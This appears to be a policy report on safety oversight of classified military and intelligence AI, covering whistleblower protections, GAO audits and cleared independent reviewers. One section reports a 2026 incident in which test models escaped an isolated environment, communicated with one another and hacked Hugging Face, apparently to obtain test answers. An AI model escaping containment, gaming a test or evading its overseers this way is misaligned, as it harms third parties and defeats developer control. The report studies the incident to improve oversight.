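Courts give agencies great freedom over security clearances because of *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a case that did not involve whistleblowing. Thomas Egan was a labourer at a submarine repair base in Washington state. The Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal convictions and his failure to disclose some of them, then removed him because every job at the base required one. The Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of the Navy's decision to deny the clearance. The majority wrote that nobody has a right to a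 clearance and that predicting who might betray secrets should be left to people with expertise in protecting them.

Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, points out that *Egan* was originally about what Congress intended in an employment statute. Officials have since cited it to claim much broader presidential power over secrets. In practice, a tribunal can check whether an agency followed its procedures in an employee's case, but usually not whether it had a good reason for its decision.

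In October 2012, President Barack Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 19 (PPD-19), which barred agencies from punishing staff for protected disclosures, including by taking away their access to classified information. An official guide, *Whistleblower Protections for Employees With Security Clearances*, directs people to take complaints of retaliation to their agency's inspector general. Employees and contractors who have exhausted their agency's process can ask the Intelligence Community inspector general for an external review, according to *Making Lawful Disclosures*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Congress wrote similar protections into law in 2014 and extended them to contractors' employees in 2018.

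Under section 3341(j) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, which covers security clearances, the engineer has 90 days to appeal within the agency and, if she loses, another 60 to appeal to the director of national intelligence. She wins if her report contributed to the decision, unless the agency shows that it would probably have made the same decision without the report. Whoever decides the appeal must give "the utmost deference" to the agency's view of the security threat, which keeps this standard from being generous. If she wins, the agency must restore her position as nearly as it reasonably can and may pay up to $300,000 in compensatory damages.

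She cannot appeal a suspension for investigation that lasts a year or less, and the agency can extend the suspension to prevent imminent harm. A year is long enough to end her involvement with the model. The section also gives her no access to a court. Her colleagues in government lose the protections in sections 3234 and 3341 if an agency head dismisses them under certain national security powers and tells the intelligence committees within 30 days.

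### What California and a federal bill would add

California's SB 53, the law on critical safety incidents, also protects some AI company employees, but probably not this engineer. Its whistleblower provisions cover people whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

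Putting one man on the wrong list falls far below the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk. Even if the fault were that dangerous, the attorney general's staff would need clearances to read about it. The option to tell a federal authority is more useful to the employee because it would give her some extra protection from her employer when she used the federal channels.

The proposed federal law is a better fit. Members of both parties introduced the U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the Senate on 15 May 2025, and a companion bill went to the House. In July 2026 the Senate bill was still in committee, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law, or dangers to public health, public safety or national security. Because it covers dangers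 to national security, the engineer would not have to argue over who counts as the public. If she won, she could be reinstated and receive double back pay.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but identify several gaps. One is that the bill would protect reports of a danger only if the company had failed to respond appropriately, but does not define an appropriate response. They warn that an employer could use any cosmetic response as a defence. The problem would be worse on a classified network, where the company could truthfully say that it had told the agency about the fault and the agency had decided to keep using the model.

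The bill also does not cover testers at independent organisations, people who refuse to follow unlawful orders, reports of violations of state AI laws, or disclosures to the public. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure only when other channels have failed or are futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. As they describe it, the bill restrains employers, so it would do little about the agency's control of her clearance.

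### The Ukraine complaint of 2019

The urgent concern process has failed publicly twice, both times over complaints about politically powerful people. On 12 August 2019, an intelligence employee complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president in a 25 July call to investigate Joe Biden. Michael Atkinson, the Intelligence Community inspector general, found some signs of political bias in the complainant but judged the complaint credible and urgent. He sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence, on 26 August.

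Maguire had seven days to forward the complaint. He instead asked the Justice Department whether he had to, and on 3 September its Office of Legal Counsel told him that he did not, in *“Urgent Concern” Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019). The office's lawyers reasoned that an "intelligence activity" means work that the intelligence agencies carry out, such as gathering intelligence, and that the president does not belong to an intelligence agency and his call was diplomacy. Atkinson had argued that the complaint fell within the director's responsibilities because they included protecting elections from foreign interference. The lawyers replied that a duty to watch for foreign interference did not make the president's own conduct an intelligence activity. They noted that the complaint had gone to the Justice Department's criminal division.

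This was a reasonable reading of the wording, but it let the executive branch decide whether Congress would see a complaint about the president. The intelligence committees learned from Atkinson on 9 September that the complaint existed. They received it on 25 September, about six weeks after the employee filed it, and the House impeached Trump in December. In 2022 Congress gave inspectors general sole authority within the executive branch to decide whether a complaint is an urgent concern.

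The change would help the engineer because an agency's lawyers could no longer overrule a sympathetic inspector general on that question. Her complaint also concerns the agencies' own work, so it fits the Office of Legal Counsel's interpretation far better than the Ukraine complaint did. But the same interpretation would exclude a failure in a purely military system, and the 2022 changes kept the phrase "intelligence activity".

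### The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

In May 2025 someone filed a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence. It alleged that she had restricted access to classified information for political reasons, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. The inspector general's office did not make the complaint available to the "Gang of Eight", the senior members of Congress who receive the most sensitive intelligence, until 2 February 2026.

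The complainant's lawyer accused Gabbard of withholding the complaint for eight months (Klepper, 2026, *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions*). Her office denied this and said the inspector general's office had not found the complaint credible. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told reporters that the law required delivery within 21 days and that he thought someone had tried to bury the complaint, according to The Republic.

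The law does not clearly settle whether the 21-day limit applied. It requires the inspector general to send the director each credibility determination along with the complaint, and the director to forward whatever he or she receives to Congress, which supports Warner. But the law also lets employees approach Congress directly when the inspector general does not find their complaints credible, and they would have little need to do so if Congress received every complaint.

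Gabbard's duty to give the complainant security instructions is much clearer, because it applies precisely when the inspector general has not found a complaint credible. Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes wrote in a letter of 24 February that she still had not done so (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). She had told the inspector general that her acting general counsel never informed her of the requirement. If that is true, nobody in her office was keeping track of a procedure that the intelligence community's top official had to follow.

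Congress also received a heavily redacted complaint. When members of the Gang of Eight asked for the intelligence report behind it, Gabbard's office refused, citing executive privilege, which normally protects the president's deliberations with advisers. Similarly, the committees might receive the engineer's complaint on time but not see the files in which the model went wrong.

Both cases are atypical. An agency has far less reason to delay a report about software than one about its own director or the president. But the engineer's complaint might embarrass the official who promoted the model, and she would need that official's superiors to act promptly.

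### Dismissed watchdogs and revoked clearances

Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020, telling Congress he no longer had the fullest confidence in him. In April 2026, Gabbard gave a much longer justification in ODNI's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026). She released documents that she said exposed a coordinated effort inside the intelligence agencies to manufacture the basis for Trump's impeachment, and she accused Atkinson of having "aggressively advanced" the complainant's story.

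In January 2025, days after returning to office, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. The White House cited changing priorities, and Trump called such dismissals very common. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. A federal judge ruled that September that he had broken the law, but did not reinstate them because he could have given notice and dismissed them again. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Tulsi Gabbard’s hypocritical chokehold on whistleblowers* also accuses Gabbard of placing someone who reported to her in the Intelligence Community inspector general's office. An engineer has to trust that the person who reads her complaint will not lose a job for acting on it, even though presidents are entitled to choose the officials who serve them.

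The administration has also revoked many security clearances. In January 2025 Trump ordered clearances revoked for former officials who had signed a 2020 letter about Hunter Biden's laptop, accusing them of using the intelligence agencies' prestige for politics. That August Gabbard announced that 37 current and former officials would lose theirs for politicising or leaking intelligence, or for serious breaches of professional standards. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that intelligence staff are learning from these revocations and a series of firings that only silence keeps their jobs safe.

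Most of the best-known targets of clearance revocations were former officials or political opponents, and none is known to have lost a clearance for reporting a software fault. The effect on the engineer is likely to be indirect. She might reasonably conclude that officials can revoke a clearance quickly and give their reasons later.

Mark Zaid, a lawyer who had represented the 2019 complainant, lost his clearance in March 2025 under a presidential memorandum stating that his access to classified information was no longer in the national interest. In December a federal judge blocked the revocation while his lawsuit continued, so *Egan* does not keep every clearance dispute out of court. But a whistleblower can discuss classified details only with a lawyer the government has authorized to hear them, and few lawyers have that authorization. If those lawyers fear losing their own clearances,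 a whistleblower may struggle to find one willing to help.

### What complaint numbers can show

Official figures offer little evidence of how well these channels work. Section 3033 requires the Intelligence Community inspector general to report twice a year on investigations and serious problems, but those reports need not include the number of complaints or reprisal claims. The GAO's 2020 review found that six intelligence watchdogs had received 5,794 complaints in the two years to September 2018 and opened 960 investigations, or about one for every six complaints. These figures cover complaints of every kind, and it is not clear how many concerned dangerous technology.

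In 2018, the Daily Beast reported on a review, never published by the government, in which the Intelligence Community inspector general's office examined 190 claims of reprisal at six agencies. The agencies had decided in favour of the whistleblower in only one case, which took 742 days. Some of the other 189 claims were surely weak, since people who perform badly at work also file complaints. But the agencies were judging their own conduct, and it would be surprising if they had been right almost every time.

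Surveys of federal employees provide better evidence about fear of reprisal. In a 2010 survey by the Merit Systems Protection Board, the appeals board in *Egan*, about a third of employees who thought they had been identified as having reported wrongdoing said they had experienced threats or reprisal. The board also found that employees cared more about whether their agency would act on a report than about unpleasant consequences for themselves. In the government's annual staff survey in the late 2010s, about two-thirds of respondents agreed that they could report a suspected violation of law without fear of reprisal. The government cancelled that survey in 2025, when the dismissals and revocations would have made its results more useful. Neither survey is a good guide to classified AI, because most intelligence agencies did not take part and neither covered contractors' engineers.

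Complaint counts are as ambiguous as counts of incident reports. If the inspectors general received no complaints about AI malfunctions next year, it could be because supervisors were fixing faults so quickly that nobody needed to complain, because staff were afraid to complain, or because staff never thought of taking a software fault to an office known for pursuing fraud.

An anonymous survey of cleared staff could separate these explanations by asking whether they had seen a model fail dangerously, whom they told and what happened next. Inspectors general could also tell AI contractors that their offices accept reports of malfunctions, then see whether complaints rise. If many of the new complaints described faults that were months old, the earlier lack of complaints would have been weak evidence of safety.

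## What can be observed of classified AI today

Without such a survey, outsiders depend mostly on auditors, a few remarks by officials and failures that happen in public. Auditors have the best access, since GAO can question officials about systems that journalists will never see. In 2026, GAO published two reviews of how well the Pentagon checks its technology.

### The October 2026 audit

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, covers Responsible AI, the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. From 12 June to 14 August 2025, the auditors surveyed ten parts of the department, including the army, the Defense Intelligence Agency and Cyber Command, and asked each about one AI project. Some projects recognise targets automatically, while others process surveillance or help commanders make decisions. The figures below come from EconoTimes'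 *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

| Subject | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment | Seven expected it, three did not know |
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some, four had not |
| Project requirements that match the Responsible AI principles | Four had none |
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance or begun to |
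| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up in guidance |

The answers on monitoring matter most for incident reporting, because if nobody monitors a system's outputs, its errors are found only when a user notices them. The seven officials who said yes were describing a plan to monitor. The three who did not know may have been asked too early, since Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said that some projects were at an early stage, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

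The answers on risk are harder to interpret. An office may have identified risks because its project is dangerous or just because it looked carefully, and it may have found none because it didn't look.

GAO warned that ten chosen cases cannot show how common any of this is across the department. Even if three projects in a random sample of ten had no confirmed plan for monitoring, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Officials also answered the survey more than eight months before the Pentagon signed its May 2026 agreements with seven AI suppliers for classified networks.

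Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) describes two written replies to GAO that are relevant to classified AI. The Marine Corps said that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. The Air Force complained that its industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. These accounts from inside the military match the two layers of Ashley Deeks's "double black box", which are government secrecy and the opacity of AI itself. Each reply comes from a single component, so other parts of the Pentagon may have better tools.

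Nobody outside the Pentagon can say how many AI systems it has. Officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and that the real number was probably higher. A separate GAO review of generative AI noted that the Pentagon is exempt from the rule requiring other federal agencies to submit an AI inventory. In 2022 GAO found that the department's own inventory left out classified activities. If it still does, the 378 may omit many classified uses, and even a complete count of incidents could not be used to calculate an incident rate, because the total number of uses would be unknown.

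The audit's stated aims, key findings and recommendations do not include incident reporting. Published accounts of the survey describe questions about risks, monitoring and oversight, but none about whether staff report failures or whether anyone tells the developer. The closest the audit comes is describing a branch of the Pentagon's central AI office that plans to gather and share lessons from Responsible AI tools and practices. That branch could also circulate fault reports if it had staff with the right clearances and units sent it reports. In an earlier review of how agencies buy AI, Pentagon officials told GAO that they were not prepared to collect lessons learned because no policy required it. That finding concerns contracts, but users who find faults may also fail to report them if no policy requires it.

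### Fewer people to do the checking

The central AI office has a Responsible AI division with ten authorised posts, one of them for an AI ethicist. By February 2026 it had filled three. According to its April records, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were unfinished.

The plan leaves most of the work of checking military AI to the components rather than the division's staff, which makes it more important for the components to talk to each other. The council that was supposed to bring them together did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four components told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that collaboration could have helped with. The council could be a natural place for one service to warn another about a faulty model, at least in unclassified terms. It has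 resumed meeting, but without a charter that defines its purpose or how often it should meet.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon write a charter for the council and address the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations by email but had made neither change by 22 October, according to NPR. Eight days is too short a time to judge it by, but officials had already told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was being restructured, which is a better reason for doubt. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce.

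The Responsible AI principles are also weaker than they may sound. They come from a 2021 memo, and Czyz told NPR that a memo is not a department instruction. In January 2026 Hegseth argued that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". He may be right that an army can lose a war by waiting for perfect software, but a department that knowingly fields imperfect models needs fault reports more than one that waits.

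The Pentagon's independent weapons testers have lost staff too. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the tests meant to show whether a weapon works before troops depend on it. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to drop any functions that were redundant or not required by law, and to cut its workforce. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), released on 30 June, found that the changes had streamlined some processes but left the office less able to oversee the 173 weapons programmes on its list.

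The office's remaining staff told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought this made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". They have an interest in saying so, but GAO reached a similar conclusion about the office's capacity. The office also lost some of its secure workspace, which made it harder for staff to oversee anything involving classified information. If limited testing misses a fault, users are left to discover it, and they may need the same scarce secure rooms to report it.

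These findings concern weapons, and the testing office might never assess a chatbot that summarises intelligence. If so, the only checks before use would come from the developer, the unit that bought it and, since 2026, a federal scheme whose details are secret.

### The unpublished framework for testing frontier models

The White House has discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic a framework for assessing the cybersecurity risks of frontier models, and does not plan to publish the details, according to Semafor. Under the framework, developers are asked to submit their most powerful models for assessment 30 days before release. People familiar with the plan told Politico that it would cover only top-tier American models and exempt cheaper ones.

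AI safety advocates have criticised the secrecy. Semafor's columnist summarised their case by saying that governments do not use secret methods to approve medicines or test cars, and that a hidden process gives the public little reason to trust that officials can evaluate the models. But he thought the critics were worrying about the wrong thing. He argued that the science of testing is too immature for there to be much to hide yet, and that the real purpose is to give the government a head start on what the models can do. That knowledge is useful for cyberattack and defence, so any government would want to keep it private.

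His two points are hard to reconcile, because a framework with little in it needs little protection. Secrecy is easiest to justify for the test tasks and the results. A developer that knew the exact tasks could train its model to pass them, and an adversary that knew the results would learn which model to steal. The list of risks that officials test for and the number of models that have failed would be much less useful to an adversary.

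Outsiders need that sort of information to learn from a later incident. If a model passed a federal test and then failed in the way the test was meant to detect, the test needs repair, but only someone who knows what the test covered can see that. The arrangements may have changed since the column appeared. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reported that by October, companies had begun to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework Trump had laid out.

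### Why a lack of confirmed incidents proves little

These findings deal with staffing, guidance and plans, so none of them confirms that AI on a classified network has contributed to any particular harm.

A suspicion would be difficult to confirm by other means. Suppose an air strike kills the wrong people and a newspaper reports that the unit used a language model. Photographs and witnesses can establish the deaths. To show that the model contributed, an investigator would need the target file, the model's output, the documents it worked from and some record of whether an analyst checked the result. All of these are likely to be classified for sound reasons. The rules would allow officials to acknowledge the strike but decline to discuss how they chose the target. The allegation might then circulate for years without anyone proving or disproving it. If it were false, secrecy would harm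 the Pentagon and the developer too.

Finding no confirmed case, even in a thorough search of the public record, would be weak evidence of safety. The less likely an incident is to become public, the weaker the evidence. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an outsider thinks classified AI is equally likely to have caused no serious incidents or ten, and that each incident has the same independent chance of becoming public.

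Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that there were ten incidents or none. If each incident independently has a 30% chance of becoming public, the probability that all ten stay hidden is 0.7^10, or about 0.028. Hearing of none should then raise the outsider's confidence that there were none from 50% to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.028), or about 97%.

If each of ten incidents independently has a 2% chance of becoming public, all ten would stay hidden with probability 0.98^10 = 0.817. For an observer who starts with even odds between no incidents and ten, hearing of none should raise the probability of no incidents from 50% to only 1 ÷ (1 + 0.817), or about 55%.

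By the same calculation, silence does not support the claim that the Pentagon is hiding disasters. At 2%, silence is nearly as likely after ten incidents as after none. Savannah River and Naval Reactors looked equally quiet from the outside, but Savannah River had thirty significant reactor incidents that the public did not know about, while Naval Reactors apparently had no reactor accident to reveal.

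### An open comparison: the Hugging Face breach

A serious AI incident in July 2026 shows what outsiders can learn when nothing is classified. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. It had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability, and it ran them in an isolated environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models got out and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, apparently because they had inferred that the site might hold the test answers.

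Hugging Face detected the attack, contained it and told the police. On 16 July it published *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which described an autonomous AI agent carrying out thousands of actions over a weekend. The company did not know whose model it was. To help other victims, it also explained that commercial models had refused to analyse the attack logs because their safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker, so it had used an openly available model on its own machines.

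OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity connected with the test. The following day the two companies compared evidence and found that they were investigating the same stolen credentials. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

The public announcement came eight days after the attack ended, very fast by the standards of the weapons plants. But OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the attack. On 27 June another alert had led staff to the same kind of test, and they advised that it did not need to be halted. In early July they discovered that models had taken control of an internal software service. They took the service offline, fixed what they had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not realize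 at the time that the models had been communicating with one another. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals could have prompted a quicker response.

Staff found a local explanation for a warning sign and carried on, as NASA staff did with the shuttle damage that Vaughan studied. No secrecy law prevented a better response.

### Whether OpenAI had to report it

Reporting the breach was probably not mandatory. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applied the laws of California, New York and Illinois to it. The breach caused no injury, death or enormous damage, so of the four kinds of critical safety incident, only deception of the developer could apply.

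The models might have deceived OpenAI, since they bypassed its restrictions to find the answers, or they might have used every means available without hiding anything. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception probably did not apply, because OpenAI was testing hacking skill and had not planned for an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was that the deception show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought a breach with limited losses fell far short of mass death or a billion dollars of damage.

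California said the breach did not meet the reporting threshold in its AI safety law, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

Arnold and Llerena object that the laws require a company to determine whether a model was deceptive, or whether the risk has grown, before it reports. Often nobody can tell until someone has investigated. They would require reports of unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or failed safeguards, even if the events caused no harm. That test would also suit classified systems better, because a unit could apply it without determining what the model intended. Even a mandatory report under the present laws would have contained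 little more than a date and a short description, so almost everything outsiders know about the breach comes from what the two companies chose to publish.

### What the public learned, and what it asked

Within days, researchers, academics and employees of OpenAI and its competitors were discussing the breach in public, and Arnold and Llerena collected their questions. Stephen Casper, an AI researcher, asked how hard the test environment had been to escape, whether the instructions had pushed the models towards cheating and how much the models differed from those on sale. Others asked how long OpenAI had taken to notice the breach and whether it had seen anything similar before.

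OpenAI's technical report later answered several of these questions. The attack came mainly from an internal research model that was trained to be persistent and that OpenAI never meant to release. The alert that led OpenAI to the attack came six days after it ended. There had been similar behaviour since May. OpenAI had promised more details from the beginning, so it might have published these answers anyway, but the questions gave readers a way to judge whether the answers were complete.

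By 28 July, OpenAI had also found smaller incidents during the review. Its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services during the attack, and a few more during other tests. OpenAI began notifying the services' owners. If an outside victim hadn't complained, these cases might have remained only in a log.

Officials could act because they knew whom to ask. On 23 July two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which named the breach as an example of the problem, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and had served a subpoena by early October. In November he sued, alleging that OpenAI's lack of safeguards had led to the attack, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). No court has yet tested that claim. Other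 developers will have noticed that OpenAI was sued despite disclosing the breach, and some may be slower to disclose their own incidents. Defenders of secrecy could fairly cite this as an example of publicity harming a company that reported an incident.

Disclosing the attack also carried a security risk, because it had relied on flaws in software that other organisations use. OpenAI therefore told the software's maker first and named the product publicly a week after its initial announcement. A government agency could stage its disclosures in the same way.

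### The same breach in a classified test

Suppose OpenAI had been running the test in secret for an intelligence agency. The models would have been less likely to escape, because classified networks are kept apart from the internet, but suppose they had still escaped and attacked Hugging Face.

| What happened in 2026 | Could it have happened if the test had been classified? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI staff see an alert in June and let the test continue | Yes |
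| Hugging Face detects the attack, tells the police and publishes an account | Yes, because it would have no idea that a secret was involved |
| The two companies compare evidence and find the link | Only if an official allowed OpenAI to reveal its side |
| OpenAI names its models as the cause | Only with the agency's consent |
| The owners of other affected accounts receive warnings | Yes, but perhaps without an explanation |
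| Outside researchers review the models' behaviour | Only researchers with clearances and a need-to-know |
| Academics and rival developers question the account | They could discuss the attack but not its cause |
| Members of Congress cite the breach in a bill | Only if the agency told them and let them mention it |
| California investigates and sues | Very unlikely, since the state would not know whom to investigate |

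Secrecy would disrupt this process at the point where the two sides compare evidence. Each company had only part of the evidence, and OpenAI worked out what its models had done partly by telling Hugging Face which credentials it had found. In a secret test, the fact that a government model had those credentials could be classified, and the official who classified it could honestly say that it revealed an American capability. The FBI might still make the connection, because Hugging Face had gone to the police and the FBI has agents with security clearances who could have matched its evidence with the agency's. The government would then know the cause and could stop the test, but Hugging Face would still be looking for an unknown attacker.

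Secrecy would hinder OpenAI's own repairs less, because its cleared engineers could still rebuild the test environment and shut down the model. But other developers, who run similar tests on similar models, would not learn that models can cooperate to escape a test.

Disclosure was also unusually likely in this example, because the damage fell on a company that held no clearance and was free to complain. Most failures on a classified network would have no such victim. If a model gives an analyst a false summary that misidentifies someone, that person will probably never hear of it, and only the first row of the table applies. Any response then depends on people inside the system, few of whom are experts in how models fail. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofit research groups, to examine how its models had behaved. An agency that wanted the same help with a secret failure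 would first have to get security clearances for the outside researchers.

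## Proposals for safety reviewers with security clearances

An agency could clear safety researchers before anything goes wrong, which would avoid delays after an incident. A cleared reviewer is a safety expert outside the operating chain of command who holds the clearances needed to examine a classified system. OpenAI, the Biden administration and several scholars have proposed versions of this idea, which differ mainly in who employs the reviewer and what the reviewer may do after finding a fault.

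### The proposals

OpenAI's version is the closest to existing practice. In its statement on the February 2026 agreement, OpenAI promised to send cleared engineers to help the Pentagon, "with cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop". It expected these researchers to help improve its systems over time, which would require them to learn of some faults. But the company did not explain what "in the loop" means, which could range from reading the logs every day to answering military users' occasional questions. The contract clauses it quoted concern permitted uses and do not mention the researchers, and it did not promise that they would report malfunctions to anyone besides the company and the Pentagon. OpenAI could terminate the contract if the government broke its terms, but that remedy does not address faults in OpenAI's own model.

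Joe Biden's 2024 memorandum on national security AI made the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the main contact for developers who volunteered their models for testing. It also directed the NSA and the Energy Department to develop classified tests for cyber and nuclear dangers. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and Donald Trump replaced the memorandum in June 2026. Britain has a similar body, the AI Security Institute. Both were set up mainly to find out what new models can do. Their staff would be well placed to investigate when one of those models failed on a military network, but they would need a mandate and an agency willing to give them access. British staff would also need US permission to see classified American information.

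Alejandro Ortega's proposed incident agency would have more power. Ortega wanted its investigators to be able to question a model extensively and have some access to its internal workings, because no existing tool can reliably explain why a model gave a particular answer. Congress would have to extend the scheme to classified models.

Ashley Deeks, who coined the phrase "double black box", has suggested an expert oversight board inside the executive branch, independent of the agencies and with access to classified information. Patel considered such oversight critical. In her Just Security essay, Deeks also proposed a joint congressional committee on AI with permanent expert staff, and a process for several agencies to review high-risk AI tools together. She would supplement these with oversight by foreign allies, state and local governments, and technology companies. They have leverage because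 the government needs their information or infrastructure, and many have already promised to keep its secrets. An allied analyst who receives a summary from an American model might well notice that it is wrong. But allies see only what the United States shares with them, and they may not want to risk losing that access by complaining.

Deeks also recommended requiring agencies to notify Congress, but Patel pointed out that existing notification rules, such as those for covert action, are written for distinct events, whereas an AI system may run in the background all day. Somebody has to decide which of its thousands of outputs to report. A reviewer who can read the logs does not have to wait for that decision.

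Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. Giving outside auditors security clearances would extend such audits to classified AI. A federal law could provide for these clearances, and the auditors might come from research groups such as METR and Redwood Research.

### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

The nuclear weapons plants have had cleared, independent reviewers since Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in 1988. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had led legislators to question whether the Energy Department could supervise itself. According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), Congress may have put the board outside the department because internal overseers might trade safety for production. By law, the board has five members, all respected experts in nuclear safety, whom the president nominates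 and the Senate confirms. No more than three may belong to the same party. About 110 staff oversee roughly 100 facilities at ten sites. The board does not oversee the naval reactor programme.

The energy secretary must give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, personnel and information that the board considers necessary. Under need-to-know rules, an official normally decides what access is necessary, but here the law lets the board decide. The secretary may refuse access only to an individual who lacks the right clearance or does not need the information for their duties.

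The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board stations resident inspectors, typically two per site, at five sites, including Hanford and Savannah River. They watch daily operations and write weekly reports. The board publishes these, along with monthly reports on the other five sites. It also accepts safety concerns directly from the public and from Department of Energy employees and contractors. Workers' allegations about quality checks on safety parts for nuclear explosives at the Pantex plant in Texas led to a formal investigation, which identified 19 opportunities for improvement in October 2025.

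Much of what the board publishes would help a safety engineer while being of little use to a bomb designer. In January 2024, for example, it warned that Los Alamos National Laboratory had not analysed some transport accidents, such as a vehicle carrying radioactive material going off a steep cliff. It also questioned the design of a planned plutonium plant at Savannah River, which relied on workers noticing a spill or fire with their own senses and leaving before they received any radiation.

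The board cannot fine anyone, set rules or close a plant. It can require the energy secretary to submit reports and can make formal recommendations, which the secretary must accept or reject in writing, with published reasons. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) notes that the board found recommendations most useful for broad problems and mandatory reports better for getting a quick response. The two can also work together. After the department rejected a 2019 recommendation on tritium facilities at Savannah River, the board required annual reports on the safety improvements there.

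### The dispute over Order 140.1

In May 2018 the Energy Department issued Order 140.1, which gave its staff new instructions for dealing with the board. The department had some legitimate reasons for the change. The old manual said the board could accept or reject the department's plans for carrying out recommendations, a power no law gave it. Officials also thought the manual did not clearly distinguish the department, which was responsible for the plants, from the board, which advised it.

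The board's chairman objected that the order improperly limited the board's access to information and purported to exempt workers at the sites from its oversight. At a hearing that August, board staff testified that they had struggled since May to get information about a worker's complaint at Los Alamos and safety problems in its plutonium facility (Insurance Journal, 2018). The department denied that it was changing its approach to safety. The following April, a board member said the department had shut the board's staff out of meetings at one site twice in a row (Leone, 2019, *DNFSB Locked Out of Meetings at Nuke Sites After DOE Order*).

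GAO found that the order contained restrictions not in the law. The board's supporters in Congress took 19 months to change the law. The change, passed in December 2019, narrowed the grounds for refusing access and made clear that the board's mission included protecting workers. The department replaced the order in June 2020 and signed a written agreement with the board in 2022.

The board was also functioning poorly during the dispute. Outside assessments in 2018 found its members bitterly divided and its staff demoralised. Staff engagement and satisfaction scored about 39 out of 100 in 2017, though the score had risen to 70 by 2024. An agency might reasonably hesitate to take advice from reviewers who could not work with each other.

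### Access and membership since 2025

DNFSB (2025) reported no refusals of access in the first half of 2025. DNFSB (2026) reported no formal refusals in the second half but complained of delays. The 10 July report to Congress (DNFSB, 2026) listed eight explicit refusals in six months and described the board's access problems as the most significant in its history.

Several of the refusals followed a memo of 10 March in which two senior officials told the department's site managers how to deal with the board. They argued that the board was only advisory, had no right to see drafts of new safety rules, and had no role in the safety of atomic weapons. They told staff who doubted that a request was lawful to withhold the information and refer the question to headquarters. The law does exclude weapon safety from the board's functions, but the next sentence entitles the board to any weapons information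 it needs for its work, as DNFSB (2026) pointed out in a letter of 29 April that reproduces the memo. The board also said that Congress had confirmed its right to deliberative information after the earlier dispute.

The board lost its place on a regular call in which officials share safety lessons between sites. It also could not complete a review of the electrical testers that protect nuclear explosives at Pantex from stray current, because officials stopped helping while they considered whether the testers were within the board's jurisdiction. The board's complaints about the Nevada test site included redacted reports, missing schedules of hazardous work and lost access to databases, according to *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026).

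Officials explained the eight refusals by saying that a meeting was internal, a document was a draft or a subject was outside the board's mission. The board did not record a lack of staff clearances as a reason for any of them. Giving AI safety experts clearances would remove one barrier, but an agency that didn't want them to see something could still use these other reasons.

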